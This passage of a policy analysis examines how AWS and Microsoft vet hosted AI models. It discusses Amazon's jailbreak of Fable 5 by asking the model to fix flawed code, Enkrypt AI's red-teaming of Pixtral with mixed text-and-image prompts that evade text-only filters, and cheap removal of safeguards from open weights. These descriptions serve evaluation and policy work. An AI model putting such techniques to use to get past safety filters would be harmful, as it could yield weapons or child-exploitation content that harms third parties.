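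Anthropic disputed how serious the finding was. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the one working attack. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but GeekWire reports that independent experts also doubted its severity.

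Anthropic still trained a new filter, which it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless programming requests. AWS says its red team helped improve the protections. A host's testing can therefore lead another company to change its model, although in this case a government order came between the testing and the change.

Both hosts kept selling DeepSeek's models, which are much easier to jailbreak but give an attacker less to gain. Nolan reports that an administration official told Axios that other models on the market didn't pose the same risk because they were no more capable than Mythos. The official said any future model above that level would have to go through the government before release. If that policy holds, the government will decide on the most dangerous models before either host has to.

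Anthropic is drafting a scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scale rates a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes, and how easily other people could discover it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on added ability. It might score high on ease, since anyone can ask a model to fix code.

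Anthropic plans to use the scale to decide how quickly to respond to faults in models it has already released. Microsoft and Amazon could use it to tell customers at which scores they would suspend a model, but neither has announced such a rule.

### The Pixtral tests

A public complaint about a model already on sale also tests whether a host will remove it. In May 2025, the security company Enkrypt AI published alarming results for two Mistral models that accept images as well as text, Pixtral Large and Pixtral 12B.

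Enkrypt AI's *Multimodal Mistral Red Teaming Report* (2025) describes tests using 500 prompts about the sexual exploitation of children and 200 about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The testers turned each prompt into a mix of text and images, because a filter that reads only the text may miss a request hidden in a picture. People helped review the models' written answers. The attacks succeeded 68% of the time on average, and 90% of the time in the weapons tests.

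Enkrypt AI also says that the models were 60 times more likely to produce child exploitation content than OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If that compares the share of prompts that produced such content, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced it for at most 1.7% of prompts, or about eight out of 500.

The comparison for weapons is less consistent. Enkrypt AI gives the multiple as 40 in its summary and 18 in its results. If Pixtral's rate was 90%, a multiple of 18 implies that the other models failed on about ten of the 200 prompts, while a multiple of 40 implies four or five. Because a few answers can change the multiple so much, the success rates are a better guide, and they are high enough to be worrying on their own.

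Enkrypt AI tested Pixtral Large through Bedrock and Pixtral 12B through Mistral's own platform. It didn't test either model on Azure. Its description of the method doesn't mention Bedrock's optional Guardrails filter, so Pixtral Large was probably tested without it.

Enkrypt AI sells AI safety and compliance products, so frightening results are good for its business (Enkrypt AI, 2025). It also published only a few heavily redacted examples, which was responsible given the material but makes the results hard for others to check.

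Mistral told Euronews that it had a "zero tolerance policy on child safety" and would examine the results in detail. It also said it was working with Thorn, a child-protection charity, on red teaming for this problem. Thorn said it was in discussions with Mistral but wasn't currently doing any red teaming with the company (Davies, 2025, *Mistral AI models '60 times more prone' to generate child sexual exploitation content than OpenAI*).

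Amazon's response is harder to establish. ITEdgeNews says AWS "emphasizes collaboration on safety measures" but doesn't quote anyone from the company. Microsoft, which had little reason to respond to the tests, doesn't appear to have commented.

AWS kept Pixtral Large on Bedrock after the tests came out. It had added the model a month earlier, on 8 April 2025. In June 2026, AWS's *Pixtral Large* still described the model and gave 8 April 2026 as the earliest date for its retirement. That date is exactly a year after AWS added the model, which suggests a routine schedule. AWS still had a model card for it in August.

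Amazon may have investigated privately and decided that Guardrails was enough, or asked Mistral for a fix that neither company announced. Pixtral isn't among the Mistral models on Microsoft's May 2026 list of partner models, but that list is only a selection, so the omission doesn't mean Microsoft refused it.

### Pressure over Chinese models

Microsoft and Amazon both sell Chinese open-weight models, while American politicians warn businesses against relying on them. On 20 November 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, published a joint report. Their committees had spent seven months examining how American companies use these models.

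The chairs compare the models to Huawei equipment, which American phone networks bought because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove equipment made by Huawei and another Chinese company, ZTE. The chairs expect models to be harder to trace than the equipment, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product.

The committees gave Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, as examples. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the three used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding projects and taking inventory. *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen on an American service provider's infrastructure, but doesn't name the provider, which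 could be Amazon, Microsoft or another company.

The committees acknowledge that running a model in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data directly to China (IANS, *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI*, 2026). AWS makes much the same point about DeepSeek. But the committees also warn that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect, and hosting the models in the United States doesn't address that risk.

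The committees' strongest example is the newest model from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, a company under US trade restrictions. An American AI developer reported in September that this model could build complete cyberattack programs about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release. But anyone can download Zhipu's model and, according to the committees, remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

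Neither host appears to refuse models because they are Chinese. Both still sell DeepSeek's models. Microsoft's Hugging Face collection may include other Chinese models. Amazon also offers Qwen on Bedrock and has let customers import their own versions of it since May 2025. The House report is only two weeks old, so it is too early to know whether either company will change its catalog in response.

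### What silence can prove

The lack of a known refusal doesn't prove that none has happened. If one host considers 50 models in a month and lists them all, while another considers 60 and refuses ten without announcing it, an outsider sees both catalogs grow by 50 models.

Silence is better evidence when refusals tend to leak. If a host has refused *n* models, and each refusal has the same independent chance *p* of becoming public, then:

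**Chance that no refusal becomes public = (1 − p)ⁿ**

If there were 20 refusals, each with a 10% chance of becoming public, the chance of hearing about none of them would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If each had only a 1% chance of becoming public, the chance of hearing about none would be about 82%.

A refusal is much more likely to become public if the model is famous. The Verge reported on Microsoft's hesitation over Grok 4 within a month of xAI's release, so a flat refusal of Grok or Llama would probably have become public too. The lack of such reports is therefore fair evidence that the hosts rarely, if ever, refuse models this prominent. It is almost no evidence about little-known models from small laboratories, because no journalist would notice their rejection.

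A model's absence from a catalog isn't strong evidence that it failed vetting either. The provider may never have offered the model, its licence may forbid resale, or the provider and the cloud company may have disagreed about the price.

The most useful record would be a yearly count of the models each host considered, listed, delayed, refused and removed, with the reason for each decision. A host might report that it considered 620 models and refused 20, of which 14 had unsuitable licences, four had malicious files and two gave dangerous answers. It wouldn't have to name the models. The count should also include models that providers withdrew after a bad test result, since a provider that expects a refusal may withdraw its model first.

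Some of these records probably exist already. Microsoft counts its reviews of generative AI and could add how many ended in a refusal. Both companies could keep a dated list of every model that leaves the catalog, noting whether the cause was age, a provider's request, a legal order or a safety fault. Providers could also disclose rejections, though few would want to.

Outsiders can sometimes get such records without the company publishing them. The House committees investigating companies that use Chinese models obtained internal evaluation records, and they could ask Microsoft and Amazon for the same kind of evidence about the models the two companies sell. An independent auditor could also check a sample of decisions in confidence and publish only the totals.

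### Whether customers' choice is enough

Perhaps the hosts don't need to refuse models at all, because customers can choose for themselves. Large companies often do, and they know their own uses better than a host does. DoorDash, for example, told the committees that its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, and that it had approved and deployed 25 families of them.

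Some customers also need a model that others would avoid. For instance, a team training software to recognise abuse may want a model that will write realistic examples of it.

Refusing an open-weight model may also achieve little, because a determined user can download it and run it elsewhere, without the filter that Foundry applies by default. This is a good argument when the model runs cheaply on ordinary computers. It is weaker for very large models, because an attacker who rents them by the token doesn't have to pay for the hardware, and it doesn't apply to models whose weights aren't public.

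The main weakness of leaving the decision to customers is that the person who chooses a model is often not the person it harms. The victim may be someone who loses their savings to a phishing email the model wrote, or a child whose abuser used the model for advice on gaining the child's trust. In these cases, the customer making the decision may be the attacker the safeguards are meant to stop.

The same is true when the customer means well. Airbnb's assistant, which uses a Qwen model, handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. These users can decide whether to use Airbnb, but few will know which model is answering, and they can't switch to another. If the assistant gives someone dangerous advice about a gas leak, Airbnb's careful comparison of prices and performance won't have protected that person.

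Amazon accepts part of this argument. Fable 5 could help people break into computer systems, and when it returned to Bedrock, AWS's security chief, Amy Herzog, wrote that the company considers its responsibilities to "the Internet and society as a whole" as well as to customers when it releases models. But a convincing phishing email is just as dangerous to the person who receives it if it came from a cheaper model that Amazon sells without requiring a filter.
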